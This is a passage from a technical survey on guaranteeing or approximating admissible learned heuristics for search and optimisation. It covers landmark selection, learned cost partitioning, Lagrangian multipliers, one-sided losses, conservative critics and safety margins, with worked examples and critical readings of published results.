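The comparison between lists creates a problem for networks whose outputs are on the wrong scale. Suppose the anchor's lowest value is 20 and w₂ is 1.5. A network that ranks states perfectly but gives values ten times too high will have nothing on its list below the limit of 30, so the program never uses it and runs plain weighted A*. _Improved Multi-Heuristic A* for Searching with Uncalibrated Heuristics_ (Narayanan, Aine and Likhachev, 2015) fixes this by using each estimate only to rank states. In one variant, the search uses each estimate to pick a state from an ordinary focal list,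 then explores the anchor's state with the lowest f. The suboptimality factor is w, and each state is still explored at most twice.

### Certifying a solution after the search

A program can also leave the learned search unrestricted and check the solution afterwards. If the solution has length C and a separate calculation proves that every solution has length at least L, then C is at most C/L times the shortest possible length. Suppose DeepCubeA solves a cube in 22 quarter turns. A lower bound of 20 proves that this solution is at most 10% longer than the shortest possible. A lower bound of 21 proves that it is optimal, because any two solutions to the same cube differ by an even number of turns, so a shorter one would need 20 or fewer.

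This is the most flexible arrangement, since the solver can be a greedy search, a language model or a person. But the user learns the gap only at the end, and it may be larger than they wanted. Narayanan and colleagues add that an unrestricted search can spend all its time on states that cannot lead to a solution within the factor w, which a focal list would exclude. Focal search can also report such a gap whenever someone stops it. In the example with w = 1.5, stopping after B would give the route of cost 7 with a proven factor of 7/4 = 1.75.

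Proving a lower bound is often harder than finding a good solution. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes a system that learns a game's rules by exploring and then proves statements about them in Lean, a program that checks proofs. On one level of the game, the language model GPT-6 Astra found a winning route of cost 22 and treated it as optimal. The system proved that no route has a cost below 19 and found one with a cost of exactly 19. Lean checks the finished proof, so its validity does not depend on how the system searched for it. However, the proofs apply to the learned rules, which may differ from those of the real game. Two other lower bounds, 20 and 47, were too high for the real game because the learned rules left out moves that the lowest-cost routes use. A lower bound that is too high makes the certified gap too small, which is the same unsafe-direction error as before.

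### When this remedy is not available

Some problems have no useful valid bound. Nobody has a proven upper bound, other than the trivial bound of 1, on the chance that a half-finished mathematical argument will lead to the right answer, so there is no useful bound to pair with a verifier's score. For the thirteen-variable drone, computing exact safety values on a grid is infeasible. An engineer may still be able to prove that a small set of slow, level flight states is safe, and a filter could keep the drone inside that set, but it would forbid most of what the drone could do.

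Keeping the valid bound can also cancel the memory savings from using a learned estimate. DeepCubeA's network needs far less memory than the tables it replaces, but a program must also store some table to keep the guarantee. A smaller table saves memory but gives a lower f_min, so the proof takes longer.

Finally, the user may need the best solution, not one within 20% of it. With w = 1, the focal list contains only the states with the lowest f, so the network can only break ties. The search must still explore every state it can reach along a path whose f stays below C*, just as A* does. Only a stronger valid bound reduces the number of these states, and if nobody can derive one by hand, the learned model must itself be that bound.

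## Models that can output only valid bounds

A learned model can supply a valid bound by choosing one for each problem or state from a family of bounds that have all been proved valid, rather than producing the number directly. A poor choice gives a weak bound, which slows the search, but the bound is still valid even if the model is untrained or the problem is unlike any in the training data.

### Choosing landmarks

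A program that has stored the road distances from a landmark town L can use d(L,G) − d(L,s) as a lower bound on the distance from s to the goal G, by the triangle inequality. If every road has the same length in both directions, swapping s and G shows that d(L,s) − d(L,G) is also a valid bound. The program uses whichever difference is positive. With several landmarks, it takes the largest of their bounds. This method is called ALT, for A*, landmarks and triangle inequality.

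On the four-town map from earlier, the roads are S–B (3 km), B–G (8 km), S–C (4 km) and C–G (6 km). Each possible landmark gives these bounds on the distance to G:

| Landmark | Bound at B (true distance 8) | Bound at C (true distance 6) |
|---|---|---|
| S | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| B | 8 − 0 = 8 | 8 − 7 = 1 |
| C | 7 − 6 = 1 | 6 − 0 = 6 |

If memory allows only one landmark, S is the best choice for trips to G. With C as the landmark, A* explores B first for no benefit but still returns the shortest route, which is 10 km.

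*AAC* (Le and Ngo, 2026) describes ways to learn which landmarks to keep. The program starts with a pool of candidates spread over the map, usually four times as many as it can store. It then looks for the subset with the highest average bound over 3,200 sample trips.

Gradient descent needs a choice that can change gradually, so during training the model may use a weighted average of the landmarks' bounds. If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the average cannot exceed the largest bound, which is no higher than the true distance. At C, weights of 1/2 on landmarks S and B give (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5 km, which is valid, but weights of 1 give 6 + 1 = 7 km, which is 1 km too high.

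Le and Ngo prove exactly which weights are safe. The absolute values of the weights must sum to at most one on two-way roads, and on one-way roads the weights must also be non-negative. Any other fixed weights give an invalid bound on some map. Several standard methods for choosing m items produce weights that sum to m instead of one. When Le and Ngo used these weights in a single average, they found overestimates in every test run, the worst about 12 times the true distance.

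After training, AAC keeps a set of whole landmarks and discards the weights, so the finished heuristic is ordinary ALT. Discarding the weights does not lower the best achievable average bound, which is the same for whole landmarks as for weighted averages.

### What learned selection saved

The usual way to choose landmarks is to place each new one as far as possible from those already chosen. Le and Ngo compared these farthest-point landmarks with AAC on six road networks and two artificial networks. They used up to three memory limits per network, for a total of 19 settings. The table gives the average number of states explored per trip in five of these settings.

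| Network and memory per location | Farthest-point | AAC | Plain greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, 64 bytes | 949 | 734 | 708 |
| New York, 64 bytes | 8,153 | 7,298 | 7,260 |
| Florida, 32 bytes | 66,932 | 53,343 | 53,068 |
| Florida, 64 bytes | 42,819 | 34,765 | 36,025 |
| Artificial network with hubs, 32 bytes | 540 | 530 | 488 |

AAC explored between 1.9% and 22.7% fewer states than farthest-point landmarks across the 19 settings. Each result comes from one set of 500 test trips. When Le and Ngo repeated eight of the comparisons on new trips, the advantage was statistically clear in seven.

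Plain greedy selection repeatedly adds the landmark that raises the average bound the most. It also beat farthest-point landmarks in all 19 settings, without using gradients. AAC explored fewer states than plain greedy selection in four settings, equally many in one, and more in 14. The two methods' average bounds differed by only about 0.4%. The savings therefore seem to come from choosing landmarks to suit the expected trips, and greedy selection, an older and simpler method, does this just as well as AAC.

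These results are for the version of AAC that uses the continuous greedy algorithm. A second version, trained by gradient descent, explored more states than farthest-point landmarks in all 19 settings, under a slightly different way of counting memory. It could have selected the farthest-point landmarks exactly, but training did not find them. Its searches took longer as a result, though they still found the shortest paths.

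A higher average bound does not always mean a faster search, because A* uses the bound at every state it reaches, while the average covers only the starting points of trips. Le and Ngo computed the provably best subset for 100 sample trips in eight settings. In seven of them, A* explored more on new trips with that subset than with the plain greedy one.

AAC's main advantage over plain greedy is that it can train together with another network, such as one that predicts travel costs from images. Le and Ngo tried this on small maps from the video game Warcraft. In all five configurations, the search still explored less with fixed farthest-point landmarks than with AAC, but the fixed landmarks had an advantage because every trip ended at the first of them.

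### Dividing action costs among abstractions

A planning program can build several abstractions of one problem, each tracking only a few of its variables. The least cost of solving any one abstraction is a valid bound for the full problem, as with a pattern database. The largest of these costs is also a valid bound, but their sum may not be, because it can count the same action more than once.

Suppose a van must take a piano and a sofa to the same house. Driving there costs 6 and unloading each item costs 4, so the true cost is 14. One abstraction tracks the van and the piano, and another tracks the van and the sofa. Each has a least cost of 6 + 4 = 10. Their maximum, 10, is a valid lower bound. Their sum, 20, is 6 too high because it counts the drive twice.

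Cost partitioning avoids this by dividing the cost of each action among the abstractions. The shares of an action may not sum to more than its cost:

c₁(a) + c₂(a) + … ≤ c(a) for every action a.

The program then finds the least cost in each abstraction, using only that abstraction's shares, and adds the results. The sum is a valid lower bound because a least-cost plan for the full problem also solves each abstraction, so no abstraction's least cost exceeds the plan's cost under that abstraction's shares. For each step of the plan, the shares add up to at most the step's full cost, so the sum cannot exceed the plan's true cost.

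Barral, Cappart and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics via Cost Partitioning*, train a network to choose the shares. For each action, the network gives every abstraction i a score Sᵢ, and a function called softmax turns the scores into fractions of the action's cost:

αᵢ = exp(Sᵢ) / ( exp(S₁) + exp(S₂) + … ).

These fractions are positive and sum to one whatever the scores are. In the van example, suppose the network splits the driving cost equally between the piano and sofa abstractions. Unloading an item matters only in that item's abstraction, so any unloading cost assigned to the other abstraction adds nothing to the bound.

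| Score for the relevant abstraction | Score for the other | Relevant share of unloading cost | Least cost in each abstraction | Sum (true cost 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 | 13.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 3 + 2 = 5 | 10 |
| 0 | 2 | 12% | 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 | 7.0 |

In the last row, the network's scores are reversed. The resulting bound of 7 is worse than the 10 that either abstraction gives without partitioning, but it is still valid. A program with enough resources to compute both bounds can use the larger one.

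A linear program can find the best shares for any state, but solving one at every state takes too long. Barral and colleagues instead solved linear programs for sampled states of small problems and trained the network to imitate the results. They tested it on six families of planning problems, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. They compared it with three other ways to divide the costs:

- Greedy zero-one gives the whole cost of each action to one abstraction.
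- Saturated partitioning goes through the abstractions in order. Each keeps only as much cost as it needs to preserve its distances, and the rest goes to the next.
- Optimal partitioning solves the linear program.

| Problem family (number of problems) | Greedy zero-one | Saturated | Optimal | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks (35) | 28 | 28 | 17 | 18 |
| Ferry (30) | 13 | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| Logistics (63) | 27 | 26 | 33 | 18 |
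| Miconic (150) | 70 | 146 | 50 | 40 |
| Spanner (30) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| VisitAll (40) | 30 | 33 | 16 | 20 |
| All (348) | 198 | 285 | 157 | 137 |

A* explored fewer states with the learned shares than with greedy zero-one on most problems that both methods solved. The comparison with the other two methods was mixed. Whenever the learned method and another method both solved a problem, their plans had the same cost, as the guarantee requires.

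The learned method solved the fewest problems because it needed too much time for each state, even though it was the only one that used a graphics processor. Predicting the shares took only 3.42% of the evaluation time on the problems the method solved, so a faster network would barely help. The planner spent most of the time preparing the network's inputs and finding the least cost in each abstraction. The shares change from state to state, so the planner cannot compute these costs once and reuse them.

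Barral and colleagues attribute the poor result in Logistics and Miconic partly to the network's inputs, which omitted relations that never change. In Miconic, a problem about lifts, these include the order of the floors. The omission weakened the bounds on large problems but did not invalidate them.

### Predicted Lagrangian multipliers

Branch and bound needs a lower bound on the objective value of any solution in a group. Lagrangian relaxation finds one by dropping a difficult constraint and adding a penalty to the objective for violating it, scaled by a number called a multiplier.

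Suppose a company must open exactly one warehouse, with space for at least 4 lorries. Warehouse A costs 50 and has 3 spaces, and warehouse B costs 80 and has 6. Only B is large enough, so the true minimum is 80. The relaxation lets the company choose either warehouse, but adds a price π for each missing space and subtracts π for each spare one. A costs 50 + π and B costs 80 − 2π, and the bound is the lower of the two.

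| Price π | Adjusted cost of A | Adjusted cost of B | Lower bound (true minimum 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| 5 | 55 | 70 | 55 |
| 10 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 | 70 | 40 | 40 |

More generally, let w·x be the cost of a solution x and Ax ≥ b the requirement. The bound for a price π is

LR(π) = min over x of [ w·x + π·(b − Ax) ].

If a solution satisfies Ax ≥ b, then b − Ax is zero or negative, so adding it to the objective with a non-negative multiplier cannot raise the solution's objective value. The adjusted value of the best feasible solution is therefore at most its true value. The relaxation minimizes the adjusted value over this solution and others, so its result is also at most the true optimum.

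A negative price can break the guarantee. If A had 5 spaces, it would be the correct choice at a cost of 50. With π = −10, its one spare space would raise its adjusted cost to 60, and B's adjusted cost would be 100. The bound would then be 60, which is 10 above the true minimum of 50.

To prevent this, Demelas, Le Roux and colleagues pass the network's output through ln(1 + eˣ), which is always positive (*Predicting Lagrangian Multipliers for Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, 2023). They also generate five sets of multipliers for each problem and keep the one with the highest bound. The optimizer's curse is harmless here because all five lower bounds are valid.

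When the requirement is an exact equality, the multiplier can have either sign. *Learning Lagrangian Multipliers for the Travelling Salesman Problem* (Parjadis, Cappart and colleagues, 2023) uses this to bound the length of the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Every round trip uses exactly two roads at each city. Without this rule, a program can quickly find the shortest 1-tree, a simpler kind of network. Every round trip is also a 1-tree, so the shortest 1-tree is never longer than the shortest round trip.

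The multipliers strengthen this bound by adding a number θ, which may be negative, to the length of every road at a city. This lengthens every round trip by exactly 2θ, which the program subtracts at the end. The added lengths also change which 1-tree is shortest. In one example with a shortest round trip of 62, the bound rises from 50 to 59. On problems with up to 200 cities, predicted multipliers reduced the solving time by 10%. On problems still unsolved at the time limit, they halved the remaining gap between the best solution and the bound.

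*Learning Valid Dual Bounds in Constraint Programming* (Bessa, Dabert and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar method on problems with several constraints, such as choosing the most valuable set of items that stays within several weight limits. The usual method improves the multipliers over many rounds for each group of candidates, and each round requires solving a smaller problem for every constraint. A network can replace these rounds or provide their starting point.

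| How the solver gets its multipliers | 50 items: time | 50 items: groups explored | 100 items: solved out of 50 | 100 items: time | 100 items: groups explored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated improvement | 158 s | 436 | 41 | 2,400 s | 4,100 |
| Network for every group | 36 s | 2,600 | 25 | 2,800 s | 146,000 |
| Network at the start, then repeated improvement | 83 s | 340 | 49 | 1,100 s | 2,100 |

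The network's bounds were weaker than those from repeated improvement, so the solver had to explore more groups. With 50 items, the solver made up for this by handling each group much faster. With 100 items, it could not, and the best method used the network only for a starting point.

On a standard set of problems from another source, the network did worse than repeated improvement until Bessa and colleagues trained it for up to two more hours on similar problems. Even then, the solver that used the network for every group ran out of time on four problems that repeated improvement solved. The network's weaker performance on these unfamiliar problems only slowed the solver, whereas an ordinary learned bound might have pruned the best solution.

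Multipliers can also connect the parts of a statistical model. Vyas and colleagues use a network whose outputs add to one part of the model exactly what they subtract from another, so the total score of every assignment stays the same. The sum of the highest scores in each part is then a valid upper bound, whatever the network outputs.

### Whether learned cost partitioning came first

In 2022, Li and colleagues made a network's outputs admissible by checking every entry of a pattern database. Barral and colleagues later described their method as, to their knowledge, "the first machine-learned heuristic guaranteed to be admissible", which is too broad given that earlier work.

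Learned multipliers are a closer precedent for the method. Barral and colleagues built on work by Parjadis, Bessa and their colleagues, whose networks used learned multipliers to produce valid bounds for branch and bound rather than heuristics for A*. They also built on an earlier proof that finding the best cost partition is equivalent to finding the best Lagrangian multipliers. *Dual Lagrangian Learning for Conic Optimization* (2024) also guarantees valid bounds for a class of continuous problems, by converting any network output into a feasible solution of the dual problem.

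Le and Ngo describe Barral and colleagues' work as concurrent with AAC, so AAC does not settle who was first. They also credit Rayner and colleagues with a 2013 method that uses sample queries to select a subset of admissible heuristics. If that method counts as machine learning, it came 13 years earlier. The new part of Barral and colleagues' work appears to be a network that chooses a separate cost partition for each state, with an output layer that guarantees admissibility.

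### What the proofs assume

The landmark bound requires exact distances on the map the search uses. If roads close or become slower, the old distances still give valid bounds, because true distances can only grow. A new or faster road can make the bounds too high. On the four-town map, landmark S gives a bound of 6 km at C. If a 2 km road opened between C and G, this bound would be 4 km too high until the program recomputed its distances.

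A similar limit applies when a network predicts the travel costs. In the Warcraft test, the heuristic was admissible for the predicted costs, so A* found the cheapest path under those costs. With AAC and the stronger image network, that path was the cheapest under the true costs only 87.0% of the time.

Rounding can also make a bound too high. AAC stores distances as 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. For a distance of 10,000 km in metres, neighbouring storable numbers are 1 m apart. Rounding two such distances can change their difference by up to 1 m, and the remaining arithmetic can introduce up to 1 m more error. Le and Ngo therefore subtract twice this spacing, 2 m in this case, from every bound.

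This allowance assumes the distances were exact before the program stored them. If they could already be wrong by up to η, the program would have to subtract another 2η. The adjusted bound is still admissible but may no longer be consistent, so A* must be able to reopen states. In all 6,000 recorded searches on road networks, the paths had the same cost as those from Dijkstra's algorithm, an exact search that uses no heuristic.

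Softmax fractions can also sum to slightly more than one after rounding. This is harmless if all action costs are whole numbers, the search reopens states, and the overestimate stays below 1, the smallest possible gap between two different solution costs.

Cost partitioning also needs correct abstractions. If an abstraction leaves out a real action that provides a shortcut, its least cost may be too high, and no division of the costs is guaranteed to correct this. The program must also compute each abstraction's least cost using the current shares. In the van example, using old tables that contain the full driving cost would again give the invalid sum of 20.

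For Lagrangian relaxation, the solver must find the true minimum of the relaxed problem or a proven lower bound on it. With π = 10, both warehouses have an adjusted cost of 60, so either one gives the minimum. With π = 20, a solver that checked only A would return 70 instead of 40. 70 is still below 80, but with π = 40 the same mistake would give 90, which is too high to be a valid lower bound.

### How tight the learned bound can be

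Training cannot produce a better bound than the best one in the family. In the warehouse example, no price gives a bound above 60, although the true minimum is 80. Even a perfect network would leave a gap of 20, which the solver would have to close by splitting the group. Demelas and colleagues report that their predictions closed up to 85% of the gap to the best Lagrangian bound, which may itself be well below the true minimum.

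AAC has the same kind of limit, because a selection of landmarks can never give a higher bound than the whole pool. Likewise, learned cost shares cannot improve on the best partition of the available abstractions. Barral and colleagues used abstractions with at most two variables, so interactions among three or more could be missing from all of them. Softmax adds a small restriction because it never gives an abstraction a share of exactly zero. In the van example, the bound can therefore approach 14 but never reach it.

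A larger family can raise the limit but requires more memory or time. For Florida, doubling the memory for farthest-point landmarks from 32 to 64 bytes per location reduced the number of states explored by 36%, while AAC's selection at 32 bytes reduced it by 20%. Doubling the memory gave a larger reduction than learning a better selection in all 11 cases where Le and Ngo's results allow this comparison. If that much memory is not available, a network that estimates the cost-to-go directly may come closer to the true value, but its structure does not prevent it from overestimating.

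## Training a network to underestimate and subtracting a margin

Training can make a network's overestimates rarer by penalizing them more heavily than underestimates. A program can also subtract a fixed margin from every output, which removes any overestimate no larger than the margin. Both methods can greatly reduce these unsafe errors, but neither proves that none remain.

### One-sided losses

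The simplest one-sided loss is an asymmetric squared error. If h is the network's estimate and y is the value it should learn, the loss is

(y − h)² if h ≤ y, and r·(h − y)² if h > y,

where r is greater than 1. Take the earlier example of two states that a network cannot tell apart, with true costs of 10 and 14. An output above 10 is inadmissible. The output with the lowest loss depends on r and on how common the cheaper state is in training:

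| Share of examples with true cost 10 | r = 1 | r = 10 | r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.00 | 10.36 | 10.04 |
| 1% | 13.96 | 13.63 | 11.99 |
| 0.1% | 14.00 | 13.96 | 13.64 |

No finite r brings the output down to 10. When the state with the lower true value is rare, its rarity cancels out the extra penalty, so the loss gives the least protection for rare classes of states, which random tests also tend to miss.

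Sahay uses this loss with r = 100 and calls it a pinball loss, but the standard pinball loss uses the absolute error rather than its square. With r = 100, the standard version would give an estimate of exactly 10 if the lower-valued state made up more than about 1% of the examples, and 14 if it made up less.

A one-sided loss keeps the output low only relative to the training value y, so y must be correct. Ernandes and Gori proposed such a loss for heuristics in 2004. Marom and Rosman (2020), in *Utilising Uncertainty for Efficient Learning of Likely-Admissible Heuristics*, point out that it requires optimal solutions as training data, which often take too much computation to find. Later systems trained on solutions from their own searches. These can be longer than optimal, which makes the training values too high, and the errors build up from one round of training to the next.

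### The Cross-Entropy Admissibility loss

Futuhi and Sturtevant avoid this problem by training on pattern databases, where every entry is a valid lower bound. Their network gives a probability p_k to each possible whole number k, and the program uses the most probable number as its estimate. Ordinary training uses the cross-entropy loss, −log p_v, where v is the correct entry. This loss depends only on the probability of v, so it makes no difference whether the rest of the probability lies above or below v. Their Cross-Entropy Admissibility (CEA) loss does distinguish the two:

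−log( Σ (k/v)^β · p_k, summed over k = 1 to v ) − η · log p_v.

Suppose the correct entry is 10 and the network gives it a probability of 0.6. Cross-entropy is 0.51 wherever the other 0.4 lies. With β = 1, the first term of the CEA loss is also 0.51 if the 0.4 is on 11, but only 0.04 if it is on 9. (As printed, the sum leaves out k = 0, although one of the tables has over a million entries of 0, so the code presumably numbers the values differently.)

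β controls how much the loss penalizes low estimates. Suppose a network cannot distinguish a group of states, some with entry 8 and the rest with entry 9. Under cross-entropy it outputs 9 for all of them once the 9s are in the majority. Under the first term of the CEA loss with β = 1, it outputs 8 unless the 8s make up less than 5.6% of the group. With β = 0.6, this threshold falls to 3.4%, so the network underestimates more often. The η term is ordinary cross-entropy with a small weight, and it pulls the network back towards the exact entry.

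A network that could reproduce the whole table would have the same best output under both losses. Futuhi and Sturtevant start with β = 1 and η = 0.1, and lower both whenever the loss and the overestimation rate stop improving. The final networks used β between 0.6 and 1, and η between 0.001 and 0.01.

### Results on Rubik's Cube tables

They trained networks on four tables, each covering some of the cube's edge or corner pieces. The last table holds the differences between a six-edge and a four-edge database, which are smaller and easier to learn. They also compressed each table to about the size of the network by merging entries. The counts in brackets are the overestimation rates multiplied by the number of entries.

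| Table (entries) | Average estimate: cross-entropy | Average estimate: CEA | Average estimate: compressed table | Overestimated: cross-entropy | Overestimated: CEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 edges (511 million) | 8.44 | 7.45 | 6.83 | 1.4×10⁻² (7.2 million) | 2×10⁻⁵ (10,000) |
| 8 corners (88 million) | 8.76 | 8.76 | 6.84 | 2×10⁻³ (176,000) | 3×10⁻⁷ (26) |
| 6 edges (43 million) | 7.46 | 6.92 | 6.68 | 9×10⁻² (3.8 million) | 9×10⁻⁵ (3,800) |
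| 6 edges minus 4 edges (43 million) | 1.89 | 1.31 | 1.05 | 0.15 (6.4 million) | 3×10⁻⁶ (130) |

The new loss reduced overestimates by a factor of 700 to 50,000. It lowered the average estimate by about one move on the seven-edge table but did not lower it on the corner table. A search with the corner table's network generated fewer than half as many states as a search with the compressed table.

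The paper's text describes these results too favourably. It gives the overestimation rate as around 10⁻⁶ for all four tables, and its conclusion says "below 10⁻⁶", but only the corner network's rate is below that. The six-edge rate is 90 times 10⁻⁶, so five million random lookups would return about 450 overestimates instead of five. The paper also calls the corner network "fully admissible", although a rate of 3×10⁻⁷ means about 26 entries are still too high.

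An output slightly above the table entry is still below the true cost h* for most cubes, but every overestimated entry breaks admissibility for at least one cube. If the corners need v moves, applying those moves backwards to a solved cube gives an arrangement with the same corners that is exactly v moves from solved, so an output of v + 1 is too high for that cube.

The rate is also an average over the whole table, and 90% of the seven-edge entries are 8 or 9. Only 33,181 entries are 4 or less. If all the overestimates were among those 33,181, the rate would still be 2×10⁻⁵, but almost a third of the entries closest to the goal would be too high.

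A network that is too small loses both accuracy and safety. Futuhi and Sturtevant shrank the corner network from 1.89 MB to 0.86 MB without changing its results, but at 0.24 MB its average estimate fell to 8.24 and about 88,000 entries were too high.

Li and colleagues describe a 2008 system called ADP that combined a one-sided loss, a decision tree that split the states into groups, a network for each group, and a hash table of correct values for states whose estimates were still too high. Adding such a table here would take about 50 KB for 10,000 exceptions at five bytes each, compared with 3.75 MB for the seven-edge network. It would also restore the guarantee, provided someone had checked every entry to find the exceptions.

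### Lowering the training targets

Without a table of correct values, a network can learn from its own estimates through the Bellman equation, as DeepCubeA does. Sahay lowers each target by a constant b, set to 0.1:

target(s) = max( h₀(s), min over steps of [ c(s,s') + h(s') ] − b ),

where h₀ is a simple admissible heuristic, such as Manhattan distance or zero. If h is admissible at every neighbour of s, the minimum is at most h*(s), so the target is too. By induction, a table that starts at h₀ and follows this rule exactly never overestimates.

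The deduction grows with distance from the goal. If each move costs 1 and h₀ is zero, a state one move from the goal gets an estimate of 0.9, and a state ten moves away gets 9. The exact rule would therefore make every estimate 10% too low.

The proof also works with b = 0, so b is there to leave room for errors in fitting the network. With h₀ = 0, an admissible network would stay admissible if it never exceeded its target by more than b at any state. But nothing enforces that limit, and Sahay's network starts from random weights instead of h₀, so its first estimates may already be too high.

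### Conservative critics

A critic's overestimates are hardest to correct in offline reinforcement learning, because the program learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and can't test its estimates by trying the actions that look good.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the critic's usual squared error. In the basic version, the penalty is the critic's average estimate for the actions the learned policy would take, multiplied by a weight α. The standard version also subtracts the average estimate for the recorded actions, which raises the estimates for actions that are common in the data.

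For example, suppose drivers in the recorded data braked 90% of the time and swerved 10% of the time, while the learned policy brakes 20% of the time and swerves 80%. With α = 1, and ignoring sampling error and later steps, the penalty changes the estimates as follows:

| Action | Basic penalty | Standard penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | −0.22 | +0.78 |
| Swerve | −8.00 | −7.00 |
| Average under the learned policy | −6.44 | −5.44 |

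The basic penalty lowers both estimates. The standard penalty lowers the policy's average but makes the estimate for braking 0.78 too high. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the basic penalty gives a lower bound for every action, while the standard penalty gives one only for the average under the policy. They accept the weaker guarantee because a bound on every action would make the estimates lower than policy learning needs. However, a planner that compares individual actions needs a bound on each of them.

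The main proofs assume a critic that can store a separate value for every state and action, and they cover only states in the data. The α they require depends on how noisy the data are and how often each state or action appears. In the standard version, the penalty cancels out if the policy matches the recorded behaviour exactly, and no α is large enough to cover sampling error. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implementations usually set α between 1 and 10 or adjust it automatically during training. Neither practice includes a check that α is as large as the proofs require.

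Conservative critics can still help a great deal. In a simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), conservative Q-learning reached about 92% of the best possible value, compared with 24.7% for a method without a conservative penalty. Imitating the recorded behaviour did better than both, reaching 96.8%.

*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) trains the critic on the rewards over several recorded steps instead of one. This moves the critic's estimates towards the value of the recorded behaviour, so a milder penalty is enough. The paper's lower bound applies to the average value of a mixture of the recorded and learned policies.

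### What a subtracted margin does to A*

One-sided training leaves some overestimates, and subtracting a margin δ from the estimate for every state except the goal can remove them. The program must keep the goal's estimate at zero, because lowering all the estimates by the same amount would not change the answer.

With the goal's estimate fixed at zero, subtracting δ does not change the order in which A* explores the other states, but it makes the search stop later. After finding a route of cost C, the search continues until every open state has an original f of at least C + δ. In the two-route graph from earlier, the route through A costs 5, the route through B costs 7, and the network's estimate at A is 6 instead of 3. Whatever the value of δ, the search explores B first and adds G to the open list at 7.

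| δ | f(A) after subtracting δ | Cost returned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7 |
| 1 | 7 | 5 or 7, depending on how the program breaks the tie with G |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |

If the largest overestimate on an optimal path is e, the bound for A* with reopening becomes C − C* ≤ e − δ, or zero if δ is larger than e. In the 15 puzzle, where solution costs differ by at least 2, the margin only has to bring the largest overestimate below 2.

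Subtracting a margin increases the amount of search. On the Rubik's Cube, each additional quarter turn multiplies the number of arrangements by about nine, so a margin of 2 could multiply the work by around 80. Many programs also replace negative estimates with zero, or use h₀ wherever it is higher. This can change the order of exploration, but an admissible estimate remains admissible.

A margin can also cancel the advantage of using a network. Futuhi and Sturtevant's networks output whole numbers, so a constant margin would have to be at least 1 to eliminate every overestimate. A margin of 1 would lower the seven-edge network's average from 7.45 to 6.45, below the compressed table's 6.83. The six-edge network would also fall below its compressed table. The corner network would still average 7.76, compared with 6.84 for its compressed table, if none of its 26 overestimates were larger than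 one move.

A constant margin lowers accurate estimates as much as doubtful ones. *GEM* (2026) instead trains several critics and subtracts a multiple of their standard deviation from their mean. The margin is zero if three critics all give 10, and 4.9 times the multiplier if they give 4, 10 and 16. Like taking the minimum of several critics, this misses errors that all of them share. Marom and Rosman train a network to predict its own uncertainty and use a low value from the predicted range as the heuristic. Margins that vary between states can change the order in which the search explores them, as well as making it run longer.

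### How Sahay sets the margin

Sahay combines lowered targets, the asymmetric loss and a constant margin. To set the margin, Sahay scrambles each puzzle 10,000 times, using between one and ten random moves, and compares the network's estimate h with the number of scrambling moves d. The largest excess becomes the margin:

δ = max over the scrambles of max( 0, h − d ).

Because d can be larger than the true cost h*, this comparison can miss overestimates. Sahay states the correct inequality, h − h* ≥ h − d, but concludes that δ is an upper bound on the overestimates. The inequality implies that δ may be too small.

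The gap between d and h* can be large. In 3×3 Lights Out, pressing a light twice has no effect, so ten independent random presses leave the puzzle only 4.1 presses from solved on average. A network could overestimate such a state by almost six presses without affecting δ. In a puzzle this small, many states also appear in the sample after a scramble of the shortest possible length, so the comparison still detects some errors. In a large puzzle, a random sample would rarely include the same state after a shorter scramble.

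Sahay tested the three components on the 8 puzzle by adding them one at a time:

| Components | Starting states not overestimated | States explored |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered targets | 91.8% | 16.4 |
| Lowered targets and asymmetric loss | 98.0% | 17.3 |
| Lowered targets, asymmetric loss and margin | 100% | 17.7 |

The first two rows are reasonable evidence that the asymmetric loss reduces overestimates. The 100% is weaker evidence because Sahay measured it on the same validation states used to set the margin. If the test compared the estimates with d, any network would score 100%, because δ is the largest excess over d on those states. If it used true costs, the result is evidence about the validation states but not about new ones. Sahay also did not test a margin on a network trained with ordinary squared error, so the experiment doesn't show how much the asymmetric loss reduces the margin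 needed.

These figures also conflict with the paper's main results, where the network without a margin already scored 100% on the 8 puzzle and explored 13.6 states. In the abstract, the full method explored 1.9% fewer states than Manhattan distance on this puzzle, but the main results give 21.1%. The abstract's figures for the other two puzzles don't match the main results either, so the size of the savings is uncertain.

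The strongest evidence is the check of all 512 states of 3×3 Lights Out. The network with lowered targets and the asymmetric loss overestimated none of them, even without the margin, while the squared-error network overestimated 69. Because the check compared every state with its exact cost, it proves that the tested heuristic is admissible on this puzzle, despite the flaw in δ. But it doesn't show that the margin works, because there were no overestimates to correct. Sahay nevertheless cites the check as confirming that the network still occasionally overestimates without the margin.

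The margin seems to have had very little effect in the other tests too. On Lights Out and the 2×2×2 cube, the average number of states explored was the same with and without it, which suggests that δ was zero or close to it. On the 8 puzzle, the margin raised the average from 13.6 to 13.8.

One-sided training itself reduced the number of cubes solved. With a limit of 1,000 states per search, the cautious network solved 58% of the 2×2×2 cubes, while the squared-error network solved 74%. The squared-error network's solutions were on average only 0.03% longer than the lengths Sahay used as optimal. Search with h = 0 solved 2%.

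Correcting the margin requires the true costs, which breadth-first search can find for puzzles as small as the 8 puzzle and the 2×2×2 cube. For larger puzzles, an exact solver is more useful than a valid lower bound L, such as Manhattan distance, even if the solver can handle only a few hundred problems, because each optimal solution gives the true cost of every state along it. Replacing d with L would make the margin large enough for every tested state, but h − δ could never exceed L on those states, so the network would not improve on L there.

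## From an error rate per state to a promise about a whole search

After one-sided training, the network that Futuhi and Sturtevant built for their seven-edge table still overestimated about 2 in 100,000 entries. A user needs to know how often the search returns a path that is not the shortest. This can be inferred from the error rate only if that rate also holds for the states on optimal paths.

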